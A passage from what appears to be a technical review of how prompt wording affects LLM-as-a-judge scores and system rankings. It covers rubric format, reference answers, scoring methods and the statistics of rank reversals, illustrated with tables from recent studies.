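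Score ranges and word labels can matter as well. *PrExMe!* (Leiter and Eger, 2024) tested 720 prompt templates on seven open models, now well out of date, that rated translations and summaries. It ranked these judges, not the systems that wrote the texts, by how well their ratings matched human ones. Changing the range from "0 to 100" to "−100 to 100" hardly affected this ranking, but changing it to "−1 to +1" affected it strongly, as did switching between two sets of word labels. Among the most accurate prompts for Llama-3-70B, 90% asked for word labels such as "catastrophic", "indifferent" or "marvelous", compared with only 8% for OpenOrca-Platypus2.

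Some of this may reflect how the models formatted their answers more than how they judged. Leiter and Eger could find no score in about 13% of the answers to their first set of prompts, and replaced each missing score with the average for that template. Their lesson for choosing between judges still applies. A single scale can suit one judge and handicap another, so each should be tested on two or three.

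*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) kept five score levels and changed only how the prompt presented them. The original prompt described the scores in order from 1 to 5. The variants listed the same descriptions from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table shows the results for the most and least stable of the five judges on 2,780 answers with human ratings.

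| Presentation | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: ρ with humans | Qwen3-8B: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: ρ with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, 1 to 5 | | 0.567 | | 0.509 |
| Numbers, 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Numbers, random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letter grades | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

Reversing the rubric changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores, typically by one point, but the scores agreed slightly better with the human ratings than before. The share of scores that change is therefore a poor guide to how much better or worse a prompt has become. The percentages also include an unknown amount of noise, because Li and colleagues did not rerun the original prompt for comparison. Their judges wrote feedback before each score, so a small difference early in the feedback could lead to a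 different score even at temperature 0.

Li and colleagues recommend unconventional but orderly formats, such as a rubric that starts with the highest score, and warn that a random order tends to make every judge less accurate. On these answers, however, GPT-4o did best with the random order, and its ρ also rose with that order on two of the other three datasets. The gains from any of these formats are small and vary with the judge. An evaluator without human ratings to test them on may as well use the ordinary order from 1 to 5, and should keep to it throughout, since scores collected with different layouts are not comparable.

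### What the rubric asks

The content of a rubric can matter far more than its layout. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested several rubric changes with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. One task was to grade school essays on qualities such as word choice, and the other was to check a model's response against yes-or-no questions about whether it had followed its instructions.

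They first asked about all the qualities or questions in one request, then made a separate request for each. In a third version, they kept the separate requests and added three examples and, where available, more context. The table shows Kendall's τ with human ratings, calculated over individual texts, not systems. The essay rows are for word choice in one set of argumentative essays, where the third version helped GPT-4o most.

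| Task and judge | One request | Separate requests | Separate requests, examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Essays, Llama | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Instructions, Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Asking each question in a separate request helped greatly on instruction-following. When a judge saw all the questions at once, it answered "yes" to nearly everything. This would be a serious problem when comparing systems, because they would all get nearly the same score. On the essays, separate requests helped only a little and sometimes hurt. Asking about several aspects in one request can also help. Thomas and colleagues got better agreement with human assessors when they asked for two aspect scores before an overall relevance score.

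The examples and context raised τ for GPT-4o on every essay quality. For Llama, they lowered it on four of the five qualities in the argumentative essays, and three of those drops were significant. They hardly helped either judge on the instruction-following task. Huynh and colleagues note that the essay examples answered the same assignment as the essay under review, while the examples for the other task came with different questions. An example probably helps most when it shows how to apply the same rule the judge is about to use.

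Breaking a rating into parts did not reliably beat a single overall rating. With no examples, GPT-4o's overall ratings of instruction-following correlated with human overall ratings at τ = 0.536, higher than any of its results for the yes-or-no questions. This comparison is loose because the two methods were compared with different human ratings. One problem with the yes-or-no method is that its score, the share of "yes" answers, gives a trivial instruction the same weight as an essential one.

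*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests how well LLM judges score plans for using software tools. An AI system receives a request and plans which tools to call, with what inputs and in what order. The judge gives the plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four aspects, and a program with access to the correct plan scores the same aspects. The judge's alignment with the program is measured on a scale where 100 means identical scores.

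A prompt that included a rubric defining each aspect and asked for structured output outperformed a free-form prompt by 4.8 to 6.5 points when Qwen3-32B judged plans by Llama-3.3-70B. When QwQ-32B judged plans by a much smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, the structured prompt did better by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but worse by 0.8 on hard ones. The rubric and the output format changed together, so it's unclear which of them helped.

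Verma and colleagues also changed the default score in their prompt for judging without the correct plan, which bears more directly on rankings. They replaced a default of full marks with 0.5 and measured alignment again on hard requests, separately for plans from five systems. Alignment rose by only 0.4 to 1.0 points for the three strongest systems, but by 4.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.6 for SmolLM3-3B. They explain that the original default gave the weaker systems credit for incorrect plans.

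This is a prompt-by-system interaction. Like a lenient persona, a generous default narrows the gap between strong and weak systems, and it could reverse a close ranking if one system's mistakes are harder to spot. A rubric should therefore include a deliberately chosen rule for doubtful cases.

### Showing the judge a reference answer

Adding a reference answer changes more scores than any relabelling of the scale. When Li and colleagues added one with a stated score of 5, GPT-4o changed 45.5% of its scores on the 2,780 answers. In a separate run, they gave GPT-4o such a reference and took the majority of three scores. Its ρ with human ratings was 0.605, compared with 0.567 for single scores without a reference. Some of that gain may come from using three scores, but most of the judges they tested became more accurate with a good reference. References with a stated score from 1 to 4 were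 less useful, and three judges tended to copy the stated score.

In the tool-calling task, Verma and colleagues found that showing the correct plan as a reference lowered average alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but improved it for QwQ-32B. They attribute the declines to the stronger judges following the reference too closely and penalising plans that did the same job in a different order.

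Verma and colleagues tested this by showing the judge a correct plan for a different request. On hard requests, Gemini's alignment was 84.6 with no reference and 78.9 with either the right or the wrong one. They take this as proof that Gemini was anchoring on the reference. But a judge that compared plans with an irrelevant reference should have done much worse than one with the right reference. More likely, Gemini became stricter because a reference was present, or because the other instructions differed, since only the prompt without a reference set full marks as the default. Supplying a wrong reference is an easy check for any evaluator. If the results are the same as with the right one, the judge is not using the reference as intended.

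### Why a good prompt may not carry over

It would be convenient if one study could find the best prompt and everyone else could copy it. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, tested this in 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The judges marked 153 psychology essays from three British universities on a percentage scale. The prompts varied in three ways, with three options for each, which makes 27 combinations:

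- **Criteria:** none, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- **Calibration:** none, the share of essays that usually receive each grade, or those shares plus a warning that language models avoid extreme marks.
- **Method:** a direct mark, an assessment of three aspects first, or a choice of grade band followed by an exact mark.

For Gemini, the criteria explained the largest share of the variation in error between prompts, at 57%. For GPT-5.4, the method explained the largest share, at 35%. For Claude, the method explained 32% and calibration 24%. These shares are rough because each rests on only 27 prompts, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 8% to 60%. The choice of prompt explained only 2.0% of the variation in individual marks for Gemini, 1.2% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT-5.4.

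The paper's headline figures are more striking. The table shows the typical error in marks (root mean square) for the best and worst combinations at each university. The last column shows the error from giving every student the average mark.

| University | Best | Worst | Average mark for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 (Gemini) | 10.94 (Claude) | 6.95 |
| B | 9.74 (GPT-5.4) | 13.89 (Gemini) | 11.44 |
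| C | 6.40 (Gemini) | 10.19 (Claude) | 7.02 |

The gaps of roughly four to five marks that Corsi and colleagues attribute to the prompt also include the effect of changing the judge, because the best and worst results at each university come from different models. The paper acknowledges that chance also widens the gaps beyond what an evaluator should expect, since they compare the extremes of many results, each based on about 50 essays per university.

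A prompt can have a larger error than giving every essay the average mark and still rank the essays correctly, so a large error does not support Corsi and colleagues' further claim that a bad prompt "actively destroys signal". A judge that puts every essay in the right order but marks each one ten points too low has a typical error of 10, which is worse than giving every essay the average mark at universities A and C. Some of the worst prompts may have produced scores that were merely too harsh or too generous, which an evaluator can correct by adding or subtracting a constant.

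The main conclusion, that the best prompt depends on the setting, is still plausible. Gemini did best with the full rubric at university A and with no rubric at university C, although samples this small could produce such a difference by chance. Weng and colleagues found something similar when they repeated their test with a second safety policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of their four main judges by harmless rewrites of the first policy, but the most affected by rewrites of the second.

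An evaluator should therefore test a borrowed prompt with the actual judge, rubric and kind of text. If human ratings are available, it makes sense to compare a few clearly different prompts on some of them and confirm the best one on the rest. If there are none, it is more useful to write the criteria plainly, use the same prompt for all systems, and run a second wording to see how much the results depend on it than to pick the prompt with the smallest wording effect, because a judge can be wrong in the same way every time.

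### The effects side by side

The table below lists the effects from these tests. The numbers measure different things, so a larger one does not mean a more harmful change. A 46% change in scores can leave accuracy unchanged, while a rise of 0.3 in τ can turn a nearly useless judge into a reasonable one. The last column shows whether the authors subtracted the disagreement between identical reruns. None of the figures shows how many systems changed rank.

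| Change to the prompt | Source | Effect | What the number measures | Reruns subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a question with a 1-to-5 answer | Bellibatlu and colleagues | −0.181 | Change in agreement between verdicts | Yes |
| Rewording a question with two possible answers | Bellibatlu and colleagues | −0.057 to −0.034 | Change in agreement between verdicts | Yes |
| New template with step-by-step instructions | Yagubyan | 5 of 20 | Majority verdicts that changed | No |
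| Rewriting a safety policy with the same meaning | Weng and colleagues | −0.8 to 7.6 points | Extra verdicts that changed | Yes |
| Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one | Weng and colleagues | 32% to 71% | Verdicts that changed | No |
| Word labels instead of numbers | Leiter and Eger | 8% to 90% | Share of a judge's best prompts that use words | No |
| Listing the rubric from 5 to 1 | Li and colleagues | 20% to 46% | Scores that changed | No |
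| Letters or Roman numerals as scores | Li and colleagues | 16% to 52% | Scores that changed | No |
| Separate requests for yes-or-no questions | Huynh and colleagues | +0.28 to +0.30 | Kendall's τ with human ratings of single texts | No |
| Structured rubric instead of a free-form prompt | Verma and colleagues | −0.8 to +6.5 points | Alignment with a program's scores | No |
| Default score of 0.5 instead of 1 | Verma and colleagues | +0.4 to +5.6 points | Alignment with a program's scores | No |
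| Worst instead of best combination of prompt and model | Corsi and colleagues | 3.8 to 5.1 marks | Increase in typical error on a percentage scale | No |

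## Sensitivity to the prompts given to the systems being tested

An evaluation with an LLM judge uses one prompt to ask each system for a text and a second to ask the judge to score it. Rewording the first prompt changes what the systems write, while rewording the second changes only the scores of existing texts. Chiang and Lee used the same 400 stories in their prompt test, so every change in scores came from the judge. Most early research on prompt sensitivity studied the first prompt and reported much larger changes than Chiang and Lee did.

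### Formatting and paraphrases

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of the prompts: they put labels such as "Passage" and "Answer" in capitals, replaced colons with dashes, or numbered the options with Roman numerals. They tested LLaMA-2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task they drew ten formats at random and subtracted the worst accuracy from the best. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76.

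In one example, a model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. It got 4.3% right when a colon followed each label and 82.6% right without the colons. Random guessing would get 25%, so the colons seem to have pushed the model towards particular wrong labels.

The best format for one model was often a poor one for another, which is a prompt-by-system interaction. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under another about 14% of the time. In three-quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Models remained sensitive to prompts even when they were large and trained to follow instructions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

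In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions given to the models. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, but the main experiment included only 16 open models. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases, and people removed the faulty ones. This left about 240 versions per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple word puzzles, and 175 for BIG-bench Hard, which has harder reasoning tasks.

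They measured how well all the resulting rankings agreed with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Without ties, it converts directly into an average Spearman's ρ between pairs of prompts:

average ρ = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

where m is the number of prompts. With about 200 prompts the two are almost equal. The average ρ was therefore roughly 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and 0.63 to 0.87 on the BIG-bench Hard tasks, so the ranking often depended heavily on the wording.

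The most striking examples are less reliable than these averages. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one paraphrase and ninth under another. In 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases had a negative τ, meaning that most pairs of models changed order. But the rankings in the worst pair would disagree partly by chance, because 175 paraphrases make more than 15,000 pairs and each accuracy came from only 100 samples, which gives a standard error of up to five points.

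Some individual effects are too large for that explanation. When asked to write a word that "excludes" a given letter, Flan-T5-large succeeded 54% of the time and the larger Flan-T5-XL 19%. When "lacks" replaced "excludes", Flan-T5-large succeeded 12% of the time and Flan-T5-XL 81%. These percentages probably come from 26 questions, one for each letter, since they are all multiples of 1/26. Even so, the smaller model went from 35 points ahead to 69 points behind.

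### How much of this came from the scoring

Some of the lowest scores in these studies are suspicious. When Mizrahi and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 which of two words rhymed with a third, it scored 8% with a comma before the options and 85% with a colon. Random guessing should score about 50%. text-davinci-003, the judge in the 2023 story experiment, scored 60% at picking the longer of two words, but only 14% when the words were in quotation marks. One possible explanation is that the models often answered correctly in a form the scoring script did not recognise.

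In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from two scoring methods. In rigid answer matching, a program compares the model's answer with the expected string of words. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", a program that counts shared words gives only half credit. In likelihood scoring, the program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, instead of reading an answer.

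Likelihood scoring can fail when the prompt asks for a particular form of answer. For example, one prompt tells the model to write "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probability of a bare "A" there may be a poor guide to the option it would choose.

Sclar and colleagues had already found signs that sensitivity to prompts depends on how answers are scored. A single formatting change moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when a program matched the start of the answer, but in only 11% with likelihood scoring. Hua and colleagues tested this more directly by running four small open models and three commercial ones on six benchmarks, using twelve prompts for each. They compared the usual scoring with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question, the correct answer and the model's answer and decided whether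 the answers matched.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts with likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the LLM judge, the average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The table shows the average Spearman's ρ between the model rankings that different prompts produced.

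| Benchmark | Models ranked | Usual scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | | 0.81 |

Hua and colleagues also give the NarrativeQA figure for the usual scoring as 0.40, but with either figure, the judge made the rankings much more stable. The remaining instability on ARC-Challenge looks harmless. Llama-3.1 and Ministral averaged 82.6% and 83.5%, less than a point apart. If they had swapped ranks under three of the twelve prompts and all other ranks had stayed the same, ρ would be 0.918, almost exactly the reported value.

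By contrast, the order of four models still changed often on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions (ρ = 0.50). Adding the three commercial models raises ρ to 0.90, probably because they stay well ahead of the small ones. A high correlation across a mixed group of models can therefore hide an unstable order among similar ones.

The MATH result shows that stable scoring does not require an LLM judge. That benchmark's program simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether two of them are equivalent, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. The other benchmarks' scorers could not recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form.

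The effect also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, where using an LLM judge cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14.1 points to 1.8. Sclar and colleagues had tested the same generation of models, so part of the sensitivity they found may well have come from scoring. But Hua and colleagues did not rerun those tasks, and the earlier study gave the models worked examples, while the new multiple-choice prompts did not.

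Correctness on single questions is still sensitive to the prompt. Hua and colleagues had three students mark a sample of the answers by hand, covering 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve prompts. Correctness was the same under every prompt for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond. This measure is strict, since one deviation in twelve makes a question count as inconsistent. Still, correctness varied across prompts for nearly half of those hard questions. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompts have minimal impact on correctness, which fits the averages better than the individual answers.

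### Newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that meaning-preserving changes to prompts could account for up to half of a model's performance variance. Its main tests covered GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, two Llama 3.1 models, Llama 3.3 70B and three Qwen 3 models. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may not apply to normal use.

The "half" is easy to misread, because it does not refer to differences between models' scores. Romanou and colleagues mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then split the variance of one model's marks:

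total variance = variance between the questions' average marks + average variance within a question

The second term is the part they attribute to the prompt. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly under every prompt and gets each of the other ten right under half of the prompts. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The variance within a question is 0.25 for the ten unstable questions and zero for the rest, which averages 0.025. The prompt therefore accounts for 53% of the variance, even though the model would score 95% under every prompt if it got five of the ten unstable questions right each time.

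The share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. These are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and could not separate the prompt's effect from ordinary variation between reruns.

Their accuracy figures are easier to interpret. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the models lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

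| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding with symbols or spaces | Personas and other additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing, the change an evaluator is most likely to make, lowered scores only slightly for every model except GPT-5. Typos lowered every model's score by several points. Answer matching doesn't easily explain that drop, because a typo in the question doesn't change the required form of the answer. It more plausibly explains some of the drop from padding. The models had to reply with a letter, and Romanou and colleagues did not compare scoring methods.

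A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. These include cases where only two adjacent models swapped places, which would leave the rank correlation ρ at 0.94. Most types of change probably had little more effect than such a swap, but quotation marks and newlines around the prompt lowered the average ρ to between 0.63 and 0.67 when the models saw no worked examples.

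Better models may be less sensitive to changes in their prompts. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), a model's performance on a benchmark explained 92% of the variance in its robustness to such changes. Some of this relationship is arithmetic, since a model that answers nearly everything correctly has few answers left to change.

### What the judge adds in exchange

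An LLM judge can remove scoring errors, but its scores may depend on how its own prompt is worded. Hua and colleagues used essentially one judge prompt, with small adjustments for each benchmark, so they did not measure this effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues built *JudgeSense* partly to measure it. An evaluator needs to know whether the judge removes more prompt sensitivity than it adds.

If the two sources of variation are independent, they combine as

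total standard deviation = √(system-prompt variance + judge-prompt variance)

When Gemma-2 was tested on ARC-Challenge with different prompts, its scores under the LLM judge had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If rewording the judge prompt independently added a standard deviation of one point, the total would be about 1.1 points, still far below the 28 points under likelihood scoring. On MATH, the same judge would add variation with almost no benefit, because the scoring program already worked well.

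One result suggests that the judge can add noise. When Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the figures barely changed. But the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy across prompts was four times as large when Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers (2.0 points) as when GPT-4o-mini judged them (0.5 points).

The exchange also depends on the judge having the correct answer, and open-ended rating has no answer key. Laddha and colleagues showed in their persona tests that a small judge can be sensitive to its own prompt even when it has the correct answer.

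In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions in three benchmarks and ranked 23 models before and after. One benchmark, AMEGA, lies between the cases above. Models write free-form answers about medical cases, and an LLM judge scores them against 1,337 criteria written by physicians. The other two benchmarks use automatic scoring. The table shows Kendall's τ between the original and new rankings.

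| Benchmark | Scoring | Synonyms | Changed sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | Comparison with a reference answer | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | LLM judge with criteria | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points but reversed the ranking of only about 3 of the 253 pairs of models. On AMEGA, it lowered scores by 1.25 points out of 50 but reversed about 14 pairs.

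Some of the MMLU drop may come from changes in meaning. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, the correct answer changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the standard name of a theory in psychology, to "Ladder of necessities".

The AMEGA result shows that rankings from an LLM judge can shift even when only the systems' prompts change. It does not prove that the judge caused the shift. Twelve of the 23 models originally scored between 34 and 38 points, so small changes in their answers could easily reorder them.

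A more direct test is to reword the judge prompt while keeping the systems' answers fixed. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports such a test with four systems and five wordings. The systems' ranking never changed on MT-Bench, but on another task GPT-4o moved between first and third place.

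## Checking whether the ranking of systems survives

To see why rewording the judge prompt changes the ranking in some evaluations and not in others, it helps to split a system's mean score under a given judge prompt into parts:

mean score = overall mean + system effect + prompt effect + prompt-by-system interaction + noise

The system effect is how far the system scores above or below the others, averaged over prompts. The prompt effect is how much higher or lower the judge's ratings are under this prompt than under the others, averaged over systems. The interaction is what remains for this combination of system and prompt after accounting for those two effects. Noise is the variation due to the choice of test items and the differences between identical reruns.

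### When two systems swap places

If an evaluator rates systems A and B with the same prompt and subtracts one mean from the other, the overall mean and the prompt effect cancel:

gap = (A's system effect − B's system effect) + (A's interaction − B's interaction) + noise

If the judge rates the two systems with different prompts, the gap between their scores includes the difference between the prompts' effects. This is why mixing prompts in the story experiment could almost erase the lead of the human-written stories.

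Suppose system A scores higher than system B under one prompt, and the evaluator switches to another. Ignoring noise, B overtakes A only if the switch raises B's score relative to A's by more than A's original lead.

*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) compares five memory systems, which are programs that help an AI agent store and look up earlier information. An LLM judge scored the systems' answers under three prompts taken from the projects behind three of the systems.

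| System | MAGMA's prompt | Nemori's prompt | SimpleMem's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGMA | 0.670 | 0.741 | 0.665 |
| Nemori | 0.602 | 0.781 | 0.649 |
| MemoryOS | 0.553 | 0.589 | 0.552 |
| AMem | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.482 |
| SimpleMem | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0.289 |

Switching from MAGMA's prompt to Nemori's raises the average score of the five systems by 0.064. MAGMA gains about that much (0.071), but Nemori gains 0.179. Nemori therefore gains 0.108 more than MAGMA, which is enough to overcome MAGMA's lead of 0.068 and move into first place. Under SimpleMem's prompt, Nemori closes only 0.052 of that gap and stays second.

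The paper concludes that the ranking is highly consistent. Nine of the ten pairs of systems keep their order under all three prompts, and the lowest τ between two prompts is 0.8. But the top two systems swap places, and each ranks first under its own project's prompt. That may be a coincidence, since SimpleMem ranks last even under its own, but a prompt written alongside a system may favor that system's strengths. It is therefore safer to compare two leading systems with a prompt that comes from neither project.

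Noise in single verdicts mostly averages out in a system's mean score. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a judge compared two models' answers to the 500 requests in Arena-Hard v2.0, a set of difficult prompts for chatbots. Rerunning the default setup changed the outcome on 21.2% of requests but moved the aggregate score by only about one point. When the judge gave only a verdict label, the share of outcomes that differed from the default was 28.2 percentage points higher than with reruns. Only 26.4% of requests kept the same outcome across all 17 runs of eight setups. These changes may not matter to an evaluator who wants to know which model is better, but they do matter to someone who uses the single outcomes as training labels.

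### How large a gap has to be

The story experiment gives a rough idea of how often a new prompt reverses a gap. The persona and the explanation request each changed the gap on four qualities, which makes eight changes, from −0.08 to +0.13. Their root mean square is

√((0.13² + 0.04² + 0.05² + 0.01² + 0.03² + 0.02² + 0.08² + 0.06²) / 8) ≈ 0.064

If the changes caused by other prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and this standard deviation, then

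chance of a reversal = Φ(−gap / 0.064)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Gap under the first prompt | Chance that a new prompt reverses it |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 38% |
| 0.05 | 22% |
| 0.10 | 6% |
| 0.15 | 1% |

With many systems, a few swaps become likely even if each one is improbable. If ten systems are spaced 0.05 points apart, nine pairs differ by 0.05, eight by 0.10 and seven by 0.15. The expected number of reversals is then about 9 × 0.22 + 8 × 0.06 + 7 × 0.01, or 2.5 of the 45 pairs, which corresponds to a τ of 0.89. The ranking as a whole would look stable, but the top two systems would still have a 22% chance of swapping.

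These percentages are rough. The 0.064 figure includes sampling noise, which alone could have produced changes of this size, so the prompt's effect may be much smaller. But a severity instruction or a new rubric could change the gaps more than these two mild additions did.

An evaluator can get a better figure from a pilot on the systems in question. If both systems responded to the same requests, the calculation for each request is

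d = (A's score − B's score under the new prompt) − (A's score − B's score under the old prompt)

The mean of d is the change in the gap, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of the number of requests. This accounts for the same texts appearing under both prompts. If the standard deviation is 0.8, a pilot with 200 requests has a standard error of 0.057, which is too large to detect a change of 0.05. Reducing it to 0.025 would take 1,024 requests.

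Pairwise comparisons need an additional check, because the verdict can also depend on which text comes first. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) tests every prompt with both orders and repeats the calls, which separates the effects of prompt and position from ordinary variation between calls. With few repeated calls, simpler measures count some of that variation as sensitivity to the prompt. Correcting for this reversed which of two judges, a Qwen model and a Gemma 3 model, appeared more sensitive to the prompt.

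### How the same standard can reorder systems

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge that treats all systems fairly can still change their ranking when there are three or more score levels, but not when there are only two. The paper calls a judge constant if its errors follow the same pattern for every system. For example, an answer that deserves a 2 has the same chance of getting a 3 whichever system wrote it.

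With two levels, good and bad, suppose a constant judge calls a good answer good with probability a and calls a bad answer good with probability b. Then

share judged good = b + (a − b) × true share of good answers

Suppose a judge approves a fraction a of good answers and a fraction b of bad ones. If a is larger than b and both are the same for every system, a system with more good answers gets a higher score, so the ranking is correct given enough data, even if a and b are unknown. A new prompt may change a and b, but it cannot change the order while those conditions hold, though it can shrink the gaps between scores. If 80% of one system's answers and 60% of another's are good, their scores are 74% and 58% when a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. When a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the scores are 56% and 52%, and noise could easily reverse their order.

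With three levels, the same scores from a constant judge can fit opposite rankings of the systems. Suppose the evaluator sees the scores in the first row of this table.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the judge gave | 20% twos, 80% threes (mean 2.8) | 40% ones, 60% threes (mean 2.2) |
| True scores if the judge is always right | 20% twos, 80% threes (mean 2.8) | 40% ones, 60% threes (mean 2.2) |
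| True scores if the judge raises 80% of twos to threes | all twos (mean 2.0) | 40% ones, 60% threes (mean 2.2) |

Both kinds of judge treat the two systems alike, but A is better in one case and B in the other. More data from the same judge would not show which case holds, because both produce the same scores. The evaluator needs outside information, such as human ratings of some answers.

The example also shows how a prompt-by-system interaction can arise even when the judge applies the same standard to both systems. If the last row is the truth, a prompt under which the judge scores accurately puts B ahead by 0.2. A prompt that makes the judge generous to middling answers adds 0.8 to A's score and nothing to B's, because only A writes middling answers, so A takes the lead.

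This is not a sufficient reason to replace every five-point scale with a yes-or-no question, because real judges are not perfectly constant. Vossler and colleagues estimated rankings on five benchmarks and then relaxed the assumption of constancy step by step. On GPQA, MT-Bench and SummEval, the rankings hardly changed, and their correlations with the original rankings stayed above 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.77 on MMLU Pro and 0.86 on Omni-MATH. MMLU Pro's ranking changed more than MT-Bench's even though MMLU Pro has only two score levels and MT-Bench has more, so the number of levels did not decide which rankings were robust. The gaps between systems seem to have mattered more, since the systems formed clear tiers on MT-Bench but clustered together on Omni-MATH.

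The same study found that a common way of calculating confidence intervals for system ranks can be unreliable. Evaluators often use bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the existing scores and ranking the systems again each time. This accounts for the choice of items but not for the judge's errors. The resulting 95% intervals contained a system's true rank only 37% of the time on Omni-MATH and 47% on MMLU Pro. A method that also accounted for uncertainty about the judge raised these figures to 74% and 100%.

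A high rate of correct verdicts does not guarantee a correct ranking either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that a judge's bias can vary from system to system. If a judge's verdicts are correct at a rate r, its score for a system can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. In the worst case it overrates one system and underrates another by that amount, so their order is certain to be preserved only if the true gap between them is larger than 2(1 − r). A judge that is right 85% of the time therefore guarantees the order only for gaps of more than 30 percentage points. To guarantee it for a gap of two points, the judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

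Real errors are rarely arranged so badly, but Dorner and colleagues describe a plausible case in which the ranking reverses completely. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and marks other systems by comparing their answers with its own. System A answers the same 80 correctly and 5 more. System B answers the same 80 correctly and 15 more. A agrees with the judge on the 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. B agrees on the 80 and on the 5 that both get wrong, so it scores 85. B ranks below A despite answering 10 more questions correctly, because the judge marks B's correct answers as wrong when they differ from its own.

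The effect was milder in real data. When Llama-3-70B, which answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, supplied the answer key for ten leading models, their order changed considerably but did not fully reverse. An LLM judge that rates prose with a rubric works differently and may make other errors. But if a judge's errors come from gaps in its knowledge, it may well repeat them however the prompt is worded, so a ranking can stay the same across all the prompts an evaluator tries and still be wrong.

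### Rankings that held

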